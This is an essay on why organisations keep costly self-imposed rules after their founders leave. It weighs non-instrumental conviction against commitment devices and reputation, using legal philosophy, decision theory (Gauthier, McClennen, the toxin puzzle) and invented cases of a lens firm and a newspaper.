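# Why organisations keep costly rules across generations, and whether such rules need a non-instrumental justification

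## What it means for a rule to outlast its reason

Organisations often adopt rules against doing things that would benefit them. A newspaper turns down advertising from the companies it reports on; a monastery forbids its monks to own property. In this report, a constraint is a rule of this kind, and its rationale is the reason its makers gave for adopting it. Some constraints last for centuries, while others disappear in the first bad year. Legal philosophers, economists, psychologists and management writers have tried to explain the difference. Much of their disagreement is over whether a constraint can last because of its good results, or whether people have to believe it is right in itself.

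In 1960 the founder of a hypothetical lens company refuses all military orders. She says such orders come in bursts, so the firm would have to hire two hundred people for each one and dismiss them when it ended. After she dies in 1988, the firm still refuses military work, even though its two main rivals earn a third of their profit from it and defence ministries now buy lenses on steady ten-year contracts. The present managers no longer mention hiring. They say the company makes lenses for seeing, not for aiming. A trust the founder set up owns most of the shares, and its deed forbids the trustees to appoint any director who would accept a military order.

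Asking why the firm has this rule could mean asking about its origin, its present merits or its present cause. The rule was first justified as a way to protect jobs. If anything justifies it now, it is a conviction about weapons. But the trust deed, rather than either of these reasons, may be what keeps the rule in force. The managers' conviction could be sincere and still have no effect on whether the rule stays, and nobody would find out unless a court struck down the deed.

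In *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes described how a rule can gain a new justification after losing its original one. A need gives rise to a rule, the need passes, the rule stays, and "ingenious minds" look for some policy that would explain it. The rule then changes to fit the new explanation. One of his examples is the Roman law on animals and slaves that did harm, which required the owner either to hand over the offender or to pay. The Roman jurists Gaius and Ulpian explained the handing over as a limit on the owner's losses, since it would be unjust for him to lose more than the offender's body. Holmes thought instead that surrender came first, to give the victim revenge on the animal or slave that had hurt him, and that payment was added later to buy off that revenge. His evidence is that the victim sued whoever owned the animal at the time of the suit,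 even if someone else had been careless with it.

### The basic terms

An instrumental justification defends a rule by its good results, so it lapses if those results change. A non-instrumental justification defends a rule as right, as sacred, or as part of what the organisation is, whatever its results. The lens-maker's concern for her workers was generous, but it counts as instrumental because she refused orders to protect them, and steady contracts make refusing unnecessary. Her successors' objection to weapons is non-instrumental, so no change in how ministries buy lenses would affect it.

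In *Building Your Company's Vision*, Collins and Porras (1996) say that a company's core values "require no external justification". To separate these from values held for their usefulness, they advise managers to ask of each value whether they would keep it if circumstances changed and penalised them for it. The chief executive of one technology company tried this on quality, asking his managers to suppose that in ten years customers cared only about speed and horsepower. They admitted that they would drop quality, so it stayed in the strategy but came off the list of core values. Leading-edge innovation passed the test. The question sorts justifications well enough, but it is a weak forecast of behaviour because managers can answer it without facing the penalty. Collins says in Fortune's *Change is Good* (1995) that a true core value seldom becomes a competitive disadvantage, and if he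 is right, such promises are seldom tested.

The same article contains a real counterpart to the lens firm. The founders of Hewlett-Packard turned down large government contracts that would have forced them to repeatedly hire and dismiss workers. Collins attributes this to their belief that respect for the individual was the morally right way to manage, so the refusal served a value they held for its own sake. He adds that the company benefited from the staff's loyalty as a result. This makes the case less useful, since we can learn little about how costly rules fare from one whose benefits make up for its costs.

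A sacred value is stronger than a value that people hold for its own sake. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines it as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance that precludes comparisons, trade-offs" and any other mingling with ordinary values. A taboo trade-off exchanges such a value for an ordinary good, typically money. The paper's examples include votes, babies and human organs. On this account, making the comparison does harm, whatever the person then decides. Someone who works out a price for a friendship has already failed as a friend, even if he refuses the money. A company might well regard a rule as part of its identity without treating it as sacred, and might quietly weigh the rule against profit every year.

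Tetlock and colleagues also warn that their definition describes what a community declares, which its members' choices may contradict. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with the violation of a sacred value once someone presents it as a routine or tragic trade-off. So an organisation's description of a rule as sacred is not by itself evidence that the rule will last.

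A commitment device is an arrangement made now that penalises or prevents breaking a rule later. The economists Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, use the term more narrowly, for an arrangement by which an agent makes some of his own future choices less attractive in order to keep himself to his own plan. They place such devices on a scale from hard to soft. A savings account that forfeits its interest after a missed payment is hard, while a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft, since raiding it causes only some discomfort. They leave out arrangements meant to influence other people, such as a threat to deter an enemy. The lens-maker's trust fits their definition badly, because she was binding other people after her death. So do many pledges by living organisations, which often serve partly to reassure customers or rivals. The wider sense covers both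 the trust and these pledges.

Their example of a runner also applies to founders. Before a ten-mile run, Rachel believes that the benefit of running exceeds its cost (B₀ > C₀), and she signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. On the road she will believe the opposite (B₁ < C₁), but the contract will keep her running if B₁ + 1,000 > C₁. Whether it does her any good depends on whether the true benefit exceeds the true cost (B > C), and the Rachel who is out of breath may know more about C than the Rachel who signed. If a founder is like the Rachel who signed and her successors are like the Rachel on the road, a trust deed with a heavy enough penalty will hold the firm to the rule whichever of them is right.

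### Three claims in one word

People who say that a lasting rule requires a non-instrumental justification may be making any of three claims.

The causal claim is that rules without non-instrumental backing do not last. A rule lasts if it survives a generation, meaning that it is still in force when the people who made it no longer run the organisation. A single counterexample would refute the strict form of the claim, and the lens firm would be one if the trust deed alone were holding its rule in place. A looser form, that such rules last less often than others, is more plausible but harder to check, because it requires counting how many rules of each kind last.

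The rational claim is that an agent with only instrumental reasons cannot consistently keep a costly rule in every case it covers. Legal philosophers call this difficulty "the gap", Larry Alexander's name for the divergence between rules and the rationales that support them. Sherwin (2014), in *Legality and Rationality*, argues that it can be rational to commit oneself to following a system's rules in all or most cases, but not rational to follow them when they appear to require the wrong outcome.

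Suppose, with invented figures, that the lens firm expects ten military offers over twenty years. Four would earn it 2 million each, and six would lose it 5 million each through hiring and dismissals. Deciding case by case, the managers would spot three of the bad offers and accept the other seven, for a result of 4 × 2 − 3 × 5, a loss of 7 million. Refusing every offer yields zero, so the firm does better with the rule. Then an offer arrives with a ten-year guarantee, and the managers have every reason to think it one of the four good ones. Given the firm's purpose in adopting the rule, they should accept. But all seven offers that they would have accepted case by case looked good to them too, and if they make an exception whenever an offer looks good, they are back to losing 7 million. It is disputed whether a consistent agent can escape this problem. Hurd (2018), in *Larry Alexander and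 "the Gap"*, calls the divergence paradoxical and seemingly impossible to eliminate, then offers grounds for thinking that it might close after all.

The moral claim is that people ought to hold some rules for their own sake. Counting the rules that survive cannot settle whether this is true, because a ban on selling children would be right even if every society that adopted one had later given it up.

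The rational, causal and moral claims do not follow from one another. Managers may keep obeying a rule out of habit, without a consistent reason, so the rational claim could be true and the causal claim false. Sacred rules might also outlast others because they attract loyal members, even if nothing about their content deserves reverence. The causal claim would then be true without supporting the moral claim.

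### Four ways in which rule and reason part

A rule can also outlast its reason in different ways, and what an organisation should do depends on which has happened.

- The facts changed. The lens firm refused military orders because they came in bursts, and now they come on ten-year contracts.
- The reason is still good, but everyone has forgotten it. A factory leaves a valuable strip of its land empty because a gas main runs underneath, and nobody now on the staff knows about the main.
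- The reason is as good as ever, but the cost has risen. A newspaper takes no advertising from companies it reports on, and those companies have come to buy most of the advertising in the city.
- The reason was never good. A shipping line lets no vessel leave port on a Friday because its founder thought Fridays unlucky.

Staff who cannot say why a rule exists cannot tell whether its reason was bad or has only been forgotten. A manager who abolishes every rule that nobody can explain will get rid of superstitions such as the ban on sailing on Fridays, but sooner or later will also abolish a rule that keeps someone from digging through a gas main. Rules whose reasons no longer hold because the facts have changed are easier to deal with, provided that someone wrote the reason down. If the lens firm had only its founder's rationale, it could drop the rule without any failure of resolve.

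The newspaper's case is different because the reason for its rule is as strong as ever, but following the rule now costs more. An instrumental defence is most vulnerable here, since the editors may agree that independence matters and still conclude, one year, that it no longer matters enough. Some organisations prepare for this with an escape clause, which states when they may suspend the rule without breaking it. Any count of abandoned rules that groups the newspaper with the lens firm and the shipping line will record sensible repeals as failures.

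### What a fair test would need

The examples people use in arguments about lasting rules are nearly all rules that lasted, and learning only from these is survivorship bias. Suppose a thousand firms each have a costly rule, which 900 defend as sacred and 100 defend as good business. If one rule in ten survives fifty years in each group, an observer who looks only at the survivors will find 90 sacred rules and 10 practical ones, and may well conclude that sacredness preserves rules, though it made no difference. Holmes's account has the same limit. He traced rules that had outlived their reasons, and his examples don't show how many other rules disappeared when their reasons did.

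*Built to Last* (1994), in which Collins and Porras set out their case for core ideology, compared 18 admired, long-lived companies with 18 decent but less distinguished rivals. Including the rivals improved on earlier studies, which had looked only at successes. But in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, Rosenzweig (2007) objects that the sources were largely press articles and later interviews, which he thinks the companies' success had already coloured. He cites experiments by Barry Staw in which members of groups that had done about equally well were told that their group had performed well or badly. Those who heard good news remembered their group as more cohesive and more open to change. People at a thriving company may likewise remember its principles as firmer than they were.

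Over the five years after the study, more than half of the 18 admired companies failed to match the overall stock market. Operating income as a share of assets rose at five of them, fell at eleven and stayed level at one. These figures count against the claim that strong values had caused the companies' earlier success. They are not direct evidence of whether the companies kept their values, which Rosenzweig did not measure.

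Memory is unreliable even over short periods. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, and two years later asked them what those strategies had been. Fifty-eight percent of the later accounts did not agree with the earlier ones. *Retrospective reports in organizational research* (Miller, Cardinal and Glick, 1997) re-examined his study and defended the use of such reports as long as the measure used to collect them is reliable. That defence is fair for a questionnaire about recent strategy, but it helps much less with a founder's motives, which successors recall decades later and have a strong incentive to make sound better.

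A fair test would therefore start from a list of rules compiled when organisations adopted them, so that the sample includes rules that did not last. It would measure how much income, membership or speed organisations gave up to keep each rule, since a rule that requires little sacrifice can last under any justification. It would also take each rule's justification from a document written at the time of adoption. Hardly any existing evidence meets all three conditions.

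There are three positions on why rules last and whether they should. The first is that a rule can outlast its makers only if the reasons for it do not depend on results, because any other reason invites each new management to recalculate whether the rule is worth keeping. The second is that commitment devices are enough, whatever anyone believes, because they make the rule harder or more damaging to break. The third is that a rule should end when its reason ends. Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), found it revolting that a rule should persist from blind imitation of the past after its grounds had vanished. Because the third position is about what ought to happen, a person can hold it together with either of the others. For example, someone might believe that sacred rules last longest and object to them for that reason.

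## The case that only non-instrumental reasons make a rule last

In *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumentally rational action from value-rational action. People act in an instrumentally rational way when they choose the best means to their ends based on how they expect other people and things to behave. They act in a value-rational way when they do something because they believe it is good in itself, "independently of its prospects of success". These correspond to the instrumental and non-instrumental justifications of a rule. The newspaper's editors, for example, might refuse advertising from companies they report on because readers who trust the paper renew their subscriptions, or because they think reporters should not live on money from the people they write about.

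People who hold that only non-instrumental reasons make a rule last rely on that difference. Weber gives some grounds for doubting that only those reasons can. He also recognised action from emotion and from ingrained habit, and an organisation might obey a rule out of habit for decades without a reason of either kind.

The American sociologist Philip Selznick made a related claim about whole organisations in 1957. He wrote that to institutionalise is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand", as quoted in AcaWiki's *Leadership in administration*. An organisation starts as a tool for reaching goals, and its members would replace it if they found a better one. It becomes an institution when they prize it for itself, largely because it meets their personal and group needs. Selznick's test is expendability, or whether members will discard a part of the structure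 once it becomes less efficient.

Seeing whether members keep a rule after it becomes costly is a better test of whether they value it than asking managers what they would do. But the same evidence can't also explain why the rule survived. If the only sign that members had infused a rule with value is that they kept it when it became costly, then "value preserves rules" is true by definition. A fair test needs separate evidence that they valued the rule. *What's So Institutional about Leadership?* (2015) examined public interviews with 52 senior executives, but executives speaking in public have reason to sound principled. Selznick may also have been less absolute than the people who borrow from him. According to *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, he saw every organisation as both technical and value-laden, with the two in continual tension, and thought that leaders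 had to uphold both.

The economist Robert Frank explained why such attachments benefit the people who hold them. Jason Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that Frank treats emotions as commitment devices. Guilt holds a person back from cheating when he calculates that he would gain by it, and anger makes him punish a cheat even when he expects to lose more than he gains. Frank opens his book with a massacre in the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. The killers damaged their own interests, but a family known for taking revenge whatever the harm to itself may suffer fewer attacks. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* calls this distinction between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward the key to Frank's theory.

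Frank's argument depends on other people being able to tell, at least roughly, who has these feelings. Someone who keeps his word only when it benefits him can't be trusted in deals where he could gain by cheating, so sensible people offer those deals to someone who would be ashamed to cheat. That person does better than the self-interested one because he keeps his word without calculating the benefit. If he kept it only to get the offers, he would lose them as soon as people noticed.

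### How a rule kept for its results wears away

Frank's argument is about the gains from a commitment, while the erosion argument is about what happens to the commitment over time. Suppose the newspaper justifies its advertising rule only by the rule's effect on subscriptions.

1. The defence covers only the cases in which the rule protects readers' trust. A carmaker that the paper has mentioned twice in ten years wants to advertise in the gardening supplement, and nobody thinks readers would mind. By the rule's own rationale, the editor should say yes.
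2. Such cases keep coming. Advertisers look for them, and so do staff with budgets to fill, while nobody on the payroll has the job of finding reasons to refuse.
3. The people who judge each case gain from finding that it is an exception.
4. The founders had seen what the rule prevents. Perhaps they once worked for a paper that went quiet about a brewery because the brewery bought its back page. Their successors have a sentence in a handbook, and because the rule has worked, they have never seen the harm.

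Sacred rules are also weakened by fading memory and by judges with a stake in the outcome. An editor who thinks the money corrupt still has a budget to fill, and may decide that the gardening supplement is not really journalism and so is exempt from the rule. But only an instrumental justification can itself be a reason to make an exception.

John Rawls's 1955 distinction between two kinds of rule explains why the first step is so hard to resist. As McClennen (1993) presents it in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, some rules are maxims, which summarise how a more general consideration has worked out in past cases. Anyone may depart from a maxim by going back to that consideration. Other rules define a practice. Participants give up the right to decide individual cases on the grounds that led them to set up the practice, although they may debate those grounds and change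 the rules by an agreed procedure. In these terms, the erosion argument is that a rule defended by its results always becomes a maxim. McClennen accepts that the standard theory of rational choice implies this. He adds that someone who stands to gain may work to amend the rule until it no longer serves its original purpose, a danger the four steps leave out.

### The arithmetic of repeated reviews

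Suppose that each serious request for an exception amounts to a review of the whole rule, and that the rule has a 90% chance of surviving each review. Its chance of surviving ten reviews is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the chance per review is 99%, the chance of surviving ten is about 90%. Over thirty reviews, one a year for roughly a generation, the chances fall to 4% and 74%, so a difference that looks small to a board in any one year greatly affects whether the rule lasts.

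These calculations assume that the reviews are independent and that the odds stay the same. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and the errors can make the results too high or too low.

If people with the same information consider the same question at every review, the first decision largely settles the other nine, and the rule has close to a 90% chance of surviving all ten, even at the lower figure. Rules may also differ in strength. If half survive each review with probability 0.99 and half with probability 0.81, the average is still 0.9, but about 51% will last through ten reviews because the weak ones drop out early. But pressure to drop a rule may grow as rivals get richer and fewer of the old staff remain. If the probability of survival starts at 0.9 and falls by two percentage points at every review, only about 12% of rules will last through ten.

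The probabilities 0.9 and 0.99 are assumed, and the arithmetic cannot show that practical rules face worse odds than sacred ones. It does show that the number of reviews matters as much as the odds in each. A rule with a 0.9 probability of surviving each review has a 73% chance of lasting thirty years if it is reviewed once a decade, while a rule with a 0.99 probability has a 74% chance if it is reviewed every year. A conviction might therefore preserve a rule more by stopping people from challenging it than by winning arguments about it.

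### Rule worship and reasons that exclude other reasons

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian who judged acts by the welfare they produce, thought it was often unreasonable to refuse to reconsider a rule. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, he considers people who want to promote human welfare but follow moral rules even when doing so leads to avoidable misery. He sets aside those who appeal to justice or fairness, but in other cases he suspects confusion, "perhaps even some sort of superstitious 'rule worship'".

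The charge is strongest against people who defend a rule by its results. Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows a rule whose general observance would do the most good. Simon Fraser University's *Principle of Utility* sets out Smart's argument against them. A rule utilitarian still bases morality on utility, the total good that acts produce. When a different act would produce more utility than following the rule, someone who cares about utility would be irrational to follow the rule, so every utilitarian should judge act by act. If we replace "utility" with "subscriptions", the argument applies to the newspaper, and the first step of the erosion argument follows. Smart was criticising a theory, whereas the erosion argument predicts that managers will sooner or later reason as he recommends.

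The weak point in Smart's argument is the claim that the individual act produces more. The act that really is best does produce more, but managers can choose only the act that looks best. Managers who can't tell good offers from bad ones, like those of the lens firm, have a practical reason to keep the rule. Smart's argument is strong again when managers can tell the difference, or are confident that they can.

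According to Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz understood some obligations as protected reasons. Such an obligation gives a person an ordinary reason to do something, protected by an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for reasons of a certain kind. The newspaper's rule gives the editor a reason to refuse the carmaker and a reason not to act for the sake of the money, so he doesn't weigh the offer against the rule, however large it is. If the rule simply had great but finite weight, a large enough offer would outweigh it.

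Obligations, as Raz understands them, can still be overridden. In Heuer's example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives way when an elderly relative urgently needs help. A rule can likewise exclude money from consideration and still yield to an emergency, so people who keep it need not be fanatics. In *Requiem for a Concept*, Moore notes how little Raz changed his idea of reasons that exclude other reasons over some fifty years of using it to explain law, authority and promising. Other philosophers reject the idea. Daniel Whiting argues that there are no such reasons, because nobody can choose which of his reasons he acts on. An individual who has heard an offer may be unable to keep it from influencing him, but an organisation can more easily prevent this by keeping the figure from the person who decides. A newspaper, for example, may forbid its advertising department to tell the editor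 what anyone has offered.

Raz's account does not require the protecting reason to be non-instrumental. The newspaper might exclude money from consideration because editors who think about money make expensive mistakes. The dispute is then about whether someone who cares only about results can keep excluding a consideration once it is clear that acting on it would bring a better result this time.

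### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka devised a test of this in 1983. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes a version in which an eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time comes.

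Kavka thought you could not win the money. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, reconstructs his reasoning. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will make no difference to that. You will therefore have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a good reason not to. You can see this tonight, and you can't intend to do something you believe you will have no good reason to do, so you can't form the intention to drink.

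A founder may be in a similar position. Suppose a firm persuades skilled workers to accept low wages for twenty years by promising never to dismiss anyone in a slump. The workers accept only if they believe the promise. When the slump comes, the firm has already had its twenty years of cheap labour, so keeping the promise would only cost it money. If the managers care only about results, and their reputation no longer matters because the firm is leaving the region, they will dismiss people. Workers who understand this will not accept the low wages. The puzzle suggests that an organisation with only instrumental reasons for a costly rule will lose both the rule and its benefits.

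In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) rejects that conclusion. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would gain from harvesting together, but the one whose crop ripens first is about to sell up and retire to Florida. If this farmer takes his reasons only from the consequences of each act, he will have no reason to return the help. His neighbour, a good judge of sincerity, realises this and doesn't help him, so both do worse. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood what his aim requires. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well life goes for someone who uses it, counting the actions it makes possible as well as those it selects. A farmer whose way of deliberating lets him make and keep assurances can get help with his harvest.

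By the same reasoning, it is rational to drink the toxin. Gauthier points out that even his opponents would approve of letting someone strap you to a couch overnight, with a timed tube in your mouth that delivers the toxin at eight in the morning, if the donor would accept this as proof of your intention. Deciding to drink achieves the same result without the painful night.

Gauthier thinks it rational to honour an assurance only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never given it. If you offered $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, you should still pay, provided the thing is worth $100 to you. But if you promised to meet someone and the meeting would make you miss an important job interview, you should break the promise, because you would have been better off not making it. He applies the same test to policies. A firm with a policy of retaliating against price-cutters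 may rationally retaliate at a loss in a particular case, as long as the policy as a whole leaves it better off.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the advertising rule has earned the newspaper 40 million more in subscriptions than it has cost in advertising. A company now offers 5 million to break it. A manager who looks only at the offer accepts. A manager who follows Gauthier's argument refuses, because the paper would still be 35 million better off than if it had never had the rule. If the company offers 50 million, refusing would leave the paper 10 million worse off than without the rule, so the second manager accepts too. Gauthier's argument would preserve a rule through many ordinary temptations but not through the largest, which people who want a lasting rule worry about most.

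McClennen's defence is more demanding, because he objects to reopening the question at all. Suppose a research institute is offered a drug company's money. It would most like to take the money and publish whatever it finds, would next prefer to refuse it, and would least like to take it and suppress unfavourable findings. Once it depends on the company, though, it will prefer suppression to losing the grant. An institute that foresees this change will refuse the money or pay for outside enforcement. McClennen considers both second best. Enforcement uses scarce resources, intrudes on privacy and restricts freedom, and it usually secures only partial compliance.

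McClennen blames an assumption he calls separability, that a person at each stage chooses as though the earlier stages had never happened. A resolute chooser drops this assumption and follows the plan she adopted, as long as no new information has come in. A resolute institute therefore takes the money and publishes. McClennen argues that this doesn't require its members to value following rules. They need only recognise that being able to keep to plans helps people get further with their own projects.

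### Objections to sticking to the plan

Levy argues that Gauthier has no warrant for extending the justification for forming an intention to the act itself. Forming the intention to drink is rational because it earns a million dollars, but drinking earns nothing. Saying that you promised yourself to drink does not help, since a selfish promise to your past self, which has already got what it wanted, creates no obligation that could outweigh a day of pain. Gauthier's argument also leaves open the possibility that you might do well to make yourself irrational for a day, in which case drinking would be lucrative but still irrational.

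Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, concludes that Gauthier's argument in an earlier version of his theory, from *Morals by Agreement*, may work only for a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If he is right, a calculating manager could do well by keeping commitments in an organisation full of people who keep them unthinkingly, but the argument would not explain how a whole staff of calculators could sustain the rule.

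McClennen concedes that his agents cooperate only if they expect others to do so, and that outside ideal conditions they often can't be sure. If a restraint benefits a firm only while its rivals share it, his argument gives the firm no reason to keep the restraint after they have given it up. The argument is also harder to apply across generations. McClennen's resolute person carries out a plan that she made and benefits from, whereas a new chief executive inherits a plan whose benefits may have gone to the founder and the early shareholders. If he treats the founder's decision as his own, he seems to be acting out of loyalty to the organisation, which is more than an interest in results.

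Gauthier and McClennen refute the strict rational claim that nobody with purely instrumental reasons can consistently keep a costly rule. They show that such a person can keep it as long as the rule has been beneficial overall and circumstances haven't changed. They don't show that he can keep it once either condition fails, and a rule that has to last for generations will face both situations.

### Coming to believe on purpose

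If conviction preserves rules better than calculation, a calculating founder seems to have good reason to acquire some conviction. MacIntosh (2022) describes agents who come to care more about keeping promises than about their original goals, because doing so serves those goals. He writes that many philosophers will call such a change bad faith and therefore irrational, but he thinks their view leads to contradictions.

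An organisation that tries to revere a rule because reverence is useful may be unable to do so, which is a bigger problem than bad faith. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes states that are essentially by-products, meaning that they arise only as side effects of actions taken for other ends. Trying to fall asleep keeps you awake, for example, and you can't become spontaneous by trying. The publisher's note to the 2017 Russian edition of Frank's *Passions within Reason* gives a similar example and adds that in many situations consciously pursuing self-interest is incompatible with achieving it. Reverence for a rule looks like a state of this kind. If a board decides to hold its advertising policy sacred because sacred policies last longer, its justification is still instrumental, and the board would lose that justification if a study showed that sacred policies don't last longer. An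 article in *The New York Review of Books* identified a paradox of this sort in Frank's theory.

The best reply is that the person who wants a belief to be held need not be the one who holds it. Nobody can revere something at will, but a founder can hire only people who already do and bring up the young among them. If she believes in the rule herself, nobody has to deceive anyone. Even one person can acquire a belief indirectly. Gauthier mentions that Elster, following Pascal, discussed this, and Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted faith to behave as believers do.

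The anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas, in *To Save Nature, Make It Sacred*, argues that practice can produce reverence as well as express it. His main case is Grand Bassin, a lake in Mauritius that Hindus regard as linked to the Ganges. Fishermen leave its tilapia and eels alone, although their catches at sea shrink every year, a road now leads to the lake, and nobody threatens to punish them. The belief began with a priest's dream in the nineteenth century, but politicians later strengthened it deliberately. In 1972 a delegation brought back a bottle of Ganges water and poured it into the lake at a public ceremony. Because Hindus had already been devoted to the lake for about a century, the case is better evidence that leaders can strengthen reverence than that they can create it.

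Xygalatas also ran an experiment in a Hindu temple and a nearby restaurant. Two players each decided, without communicating, how much to take from a shared pool of money. Whatever they left grew by half and they split it, but both got nothing if their combined requests exceeded the pool. Players in the temple took 26% less on average, and were more than twice as likely to explain their choice by fairness or duty. He and his colleagues found the same effect among Christians in a church, and even among people in the sacred places of other religions. Since the researchers assigned the locations at random, personality differences can't explain the result. The experiment shows that a setting can change how people weigh gain against duty during a game, but it doesn't show that an organisation can keep its staff thinking that way for thirty years.

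His example from Bali fits the division between founders and believers better. Farmers there shared irrigation water by a ritual calendar that temple priests administered. In the 1970s the Indonesian government forced them to adopt fast-growing rice, fertilisers and pesticides. Pests and crop failures followed, and less than two decades later the government restored the temple system because it gave better results. The officials had an instrumental reason to keep the rituals and the farmers had a religious one. The arrangement works as long as the two groups stay distinct, but it leaves the system dependent on officials who could change their minds if a better fertiliser appeared.

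The organisation must also keep recruiting believers after its founder dies. Leaders who share the belief will choose successors who share it, but leaders who have begun to calculate will find believers inconvenient because they refuse profitable exceptions. The risk of losing the belief therefore compounds over successions, as the risk of losing a rule compounds over reviews. If each generation of leaders hands on the belief with probability 0.9, it survives five successions 59% of the time. The belief still helps the rule last, because an organisation changes its leaders far less often than someone offers it money to break the rule.

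### Whether an organisation can have a reason

Selznick wrote of organisations that acquire value, but it is their members who value things. If the members disagree, it is unclear whose reason counts as the organisation's. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit start from a difficulty with majority voting and argue that a group can hold judgments of its own if its procedures keep those judgments consistent.

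Suppose three directors of the newspaper agree to keep the rule only if it protects readers' trust and trust is worth more than the lost revenue. Anna accepts both points and votes to keep it. Ben accepts that the rule protects trust but thinks the revenue is worth more. Clara thinks trust is worth more but doubts that the rule protects it. Two of the three accept each point, but two also vote to abolish the rule. If the board instead votes on each point separately and lets those results decide, the paper keeps its rule. On List and Pettit's account, the organisation then has a reason that most of its directors don't act on as individuals.

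A board can also keep a rule unanimously when most of its members reject each reason for it. Suppose one director considers the advertising money corrupt, another thinks the rule is good for subscriptions, and a third keeps it because he promised the founder. If they voted on each reason separately, each would lose two to one, yet all three vote for the rule. If the first director retires and her successor sees no point in the rule, it still passes two to one. The rule can therefore outlast the only director who objects to the money itself, as long as the other two stay and don't change their minds.

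## The case that commitment devices are enough

The newspaper in the last example keeps its advertising rule although most of its directors reject each reason for it. People who hold the second position do not find this odd. They think a rule lasts when the people in charge would lose more than they would gain by breaking it, and that a founder can arrange this. McClennen called outside enforcement second best, because resolute people would not need to spend resources on it. Defenders of commitment devices can agree and point out that a founder cannot count on resolute successors.

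### Tying one's own hands

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its modern form. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that a person can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he won't pay it. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, she has to accept that price.

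The same reasoning applies to promises. Schelling notes that the law gives corporations the "right" to be sued. Nobody would lend to a company that no court could force to keep its promises, even though this right looks like a burden once a lawsuit begins. An enforceable promise also avoids the toxin puzzle, since workers who can sue need not care what reasons the managers will have when the slump comes.

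Schelling saw a weakness in his example. The seller can visit the man who took the bet and offer him a little money to cancel it. If he refuses, she can threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave him with nothing. The bet has then only changed whom she must persuade, so it works better if the third party is hard to reach or would lose by giving in. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagines institutions that take on many such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

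### Ulysses and the people he bound

Jon Elster took his model of self-binding from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) applied the idea to individuals and, more cautiously, to societies. "Ulysses Revisited", the first chapter of his later book *Ulysses Unbound*, describes how people restrict themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or keeping themselves from learning that it exists.

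By then Elster had changed his mind about societies. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to that book, Elster (2000) credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that politicians only want to tie other people's hands. Elster considers this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He adds that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

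Elster's self-critical essay *Ulises revisitado* gives examples of constitutional rules that bind people other than those who wrote them. In 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the French constituent assembly was meeting. The assembly's constitution of 1791 forbade him to bring regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless it agreed. The king had no part in writing that clause, so the assembly was binding him, not itself. Elster also imagines a constitutional convention where a 51% majority favours strong property rights but expects to lose its majority. It can write those rights into the constitution by a simple majority and require 67% to remove them. Elster accepts that self-binding sometimes happens. In 1989–90, for example, Hungary's constituent assembly deliberately created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws.

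His other objection is that an individual can bind himself through an institution he doesn't control, but a society has almost nothing outside itself to enforce its commitments, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Someone who fears squandering an inheritance, for example, can buy a certificate that he cannot cash for a year.

An organisation is better placed than a society to bind itself, because courts, lenders and regulators outside it can hold it to its commitments. Seip's remark still applies to most founders, though, because a device like the lens-maker's trust has to bind successors who may want to be rid of it.

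### When a reputation is enough

Sometimes a rule needs no device, because the people who could break it would lose too much trust. Schelling observes that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. Game theorists state the condition exactly. Let b be the yearly benefit of being known to keep the rule, such as the extra subscriptions from readers who trust the newspaper. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that managers give to next year compared with this one. A benefit b then counts as δb if it arrives next year, δ²b if it arrives the year after, and so on. If breaking the rule destroys the reputation for good, the managers lose

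δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb/(1 − δ).

They keep the rule as long as the one-off gain from breaking it, c, is no larger:

c ≤ δb/(1 − δ).

If b is 1 million a year and δ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.9/0.1, or 9 million, and the managers turn down an advertiser who offers 6 million. If δ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.8/0.2, or 4 million, and they accept, even though their opinion of advertising is the same. δ reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that the paper will still exist next year. Managers who would otherwise weigh next year at 0.95 end up near 0.9 if they see a 5% risk of closure, and near 0.8 if they see a 16% risk. A few bad years could raise their estimate of the risk by that much.

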